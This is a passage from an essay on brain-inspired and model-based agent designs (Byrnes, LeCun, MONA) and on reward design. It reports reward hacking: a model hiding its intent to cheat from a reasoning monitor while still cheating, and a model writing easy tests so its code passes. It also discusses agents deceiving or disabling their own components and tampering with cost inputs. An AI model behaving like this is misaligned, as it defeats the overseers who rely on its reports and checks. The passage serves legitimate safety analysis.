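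Byrnes later developed this into a general account of the brain. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem builds a model of the world and makes plans. The steering subsystem is largely fixed by genes and computes the rewards. Byrnes argues that it must remain more or less unchanged by learning, because if it learned to maximise a signal that it computes itself, it would just raise the signal.

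He has applied the idea to the rats that suddenly approached the salt lever. He proposes that the learning subsystem predicts that a salty taste will follow the lever, and that the steering subsystem, which monitors the body's sodium, now assigns that prediction a positive value. This would account for why only the salt lever became attractive, which Robinson and Berridge's formula does not explain.

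If reward signals stopped reaching an agent built like this, it would keep its learned values, and its steering subsystem might still be able to respond to imagined outcomes. But the design creates a new problem, because its parts can conflict. Byrnes describes turning back from a narrow footbridge that he knew was safe, because his brainstem still reacted as if it were dangerous. In an artificial agent, the planning part might learn to deceive or disable the others. He doesn't think this is inevitable, since a person who could edit their own brain wouldn't want to retrain their eyesight to show them pleasant things. But he expects a dangerous period in training if the planning part becomes able to undermine the other parts before it has learned to value them.

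### A planner with a fixed cost

Yann LeCun set out a similar division for machines in 2022, in a paper called *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His agent learns a world model by predicting what it will observe. It plans by imagining sequences of actions and choosing the one with the lowest total cost:

cost of a plan = Σ [intrinsic cost(s) + critic(s)],

where the sum runs over the predicted situations s. The intrinsic cost measures how bad a situation is in itself, as pain or hunger might, and learning can't alter it. The critic is a trainable network that predicts the intrinsic cost still to come. Another module changes the weights of the different costs to suit the task.

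In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns what reward a situation gives by trying it. LeCun's agent contains the cost function, so it can plan by backpropagation, as in his earlier work. Meta's V-JEPA 2 robots used a simplified version of this approach, in which the cost was the distance between the predicted outcome and a photograph of the goal.

This planner needs no external signal to score a plan, so no such signal can jam it. If a fault made the intrinsic cost constant, the critic's old estimates would still distinguish between plans until further training made them all the same. But even if learning can't alter the cost, a robot could still open its own casing, or hold up a photograph to change the cost module's input.

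A fixed cost also has to be right from the beginning. Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun hadn't explained which intrinsic costs would make a very capable agent care about people. Marklund and colleagues warn that pursuing a fixed objective can end in catastrophe. Their warning applies here too, because an agent with a better world model will exploit any mistake in the cost more thoroughly.

### Whether this is still reinforcement learning

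LeCun presents his design as an alternative to reinforcement learning, and there is a good case that it is one. Most of its learning comes from prediction, and its preferences come from a function inside the agent, not from rewards discovered by trial and error. Dewey's and Hibbard's agents don't need a reward signal. In Byrnes's account, reward matters, but the brain learns much of perception from something else. These designs all differ from reinforcement learning if the term means gradually shaping an agent with a single stream of rewards.

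These designs can also reasonably be seen as forms of reinforcement learning. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Everitt and colleagues apply the term "RL agent" to anything that maximises a cumulative reward signal, and Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call current-reward-function optimisation a slight change to the standard framework. *Value learners & wireheading* points out that the bracketed part of the formula for Dewey's value learner is itself a utility function of the history. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if it had always had one fixed utility function, which supports Welch's complaint that it is a reward maximiser with a different algorithm. Byrnes's own *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes human intelligence as the product of model-based reinforcement learning within a lifetime, with evolution supplying the reward functions and the learning algorithms.

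The two answers use different definitions of reinforcement learning. Almost all these designs qualify if the term covers any method of maximising a total score. If it requires an agent's preferences to come only from a reward signal it receives, most of them don't qualify, and the slogan about reward gradients doesn't apply to them. Under either definition, the planner still needs scores that differ, but the designs change how easily a fault or the agent itself can make those scores equal.

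### Choosing what to reward

Someone still has to decide what the score in these designs should measure. In late 2025 Byrnes called for a research field devoted to reward function design, which he thinks has received far less attention than learning algorithms. He mainly distinguishes "behaviourist" reward functions, which depend only on an agent's actions and their effects in the world, from those that also depend on what the agent is thinking.

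Byrnes's *Self-dialogue*, from earlier that year, is a debate between an optimist and a pessimist about giving a brain-like AI a behaviourist reward function. The pessimist expects the AI to scheme because it wants reward for its own sake or wants to force people to provide it. Byrnes worries more broadly that a reward based on behaviour can punish only deception somebody detects, so the AI learns to avoid being caught. People can feel ashamed of a lie nobody will ever discover, which suggests that some human rewards respond to thoughts.

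Rewarding thoughts has its own risks. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks and often said in its written reasoning that it intended to. They used another model to read this reasoning and penalised any sign of cheating. With enough training, the model stopped mentioning its intention but often kept cheating. Demski's split suggests that letting the penalty change what the agent chooses, but not how it represents the world, might prevent this. A language model's written reasoning lacks this protection because the same training shapes both the reasoning and the answer.

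Another approach is to limit how far ahead the agent pursues reward. Cohen and colleagues had discussed short-sighted agents as a possible answer to reward tampering, though with reservations. In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a version called MONA. The agent tries to maximise only the reward for its current step, and an overseer sets that reward by judging whether the step is likely to lead to a good outcome. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that its program would pass. With MONA, the test-writing step earned no reward for the program passing later, so training did not encourage the model to make the tests easier.

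Under MONA, the overseer has to do the planning that the agent no longer does. A cup robot trained this way would enter the empty hallway because the overseer approved of the step, much as a short-sighted robot would if it got three points for going in. If the overseer did not know about the canteen, the robot would have no reason to go that way.
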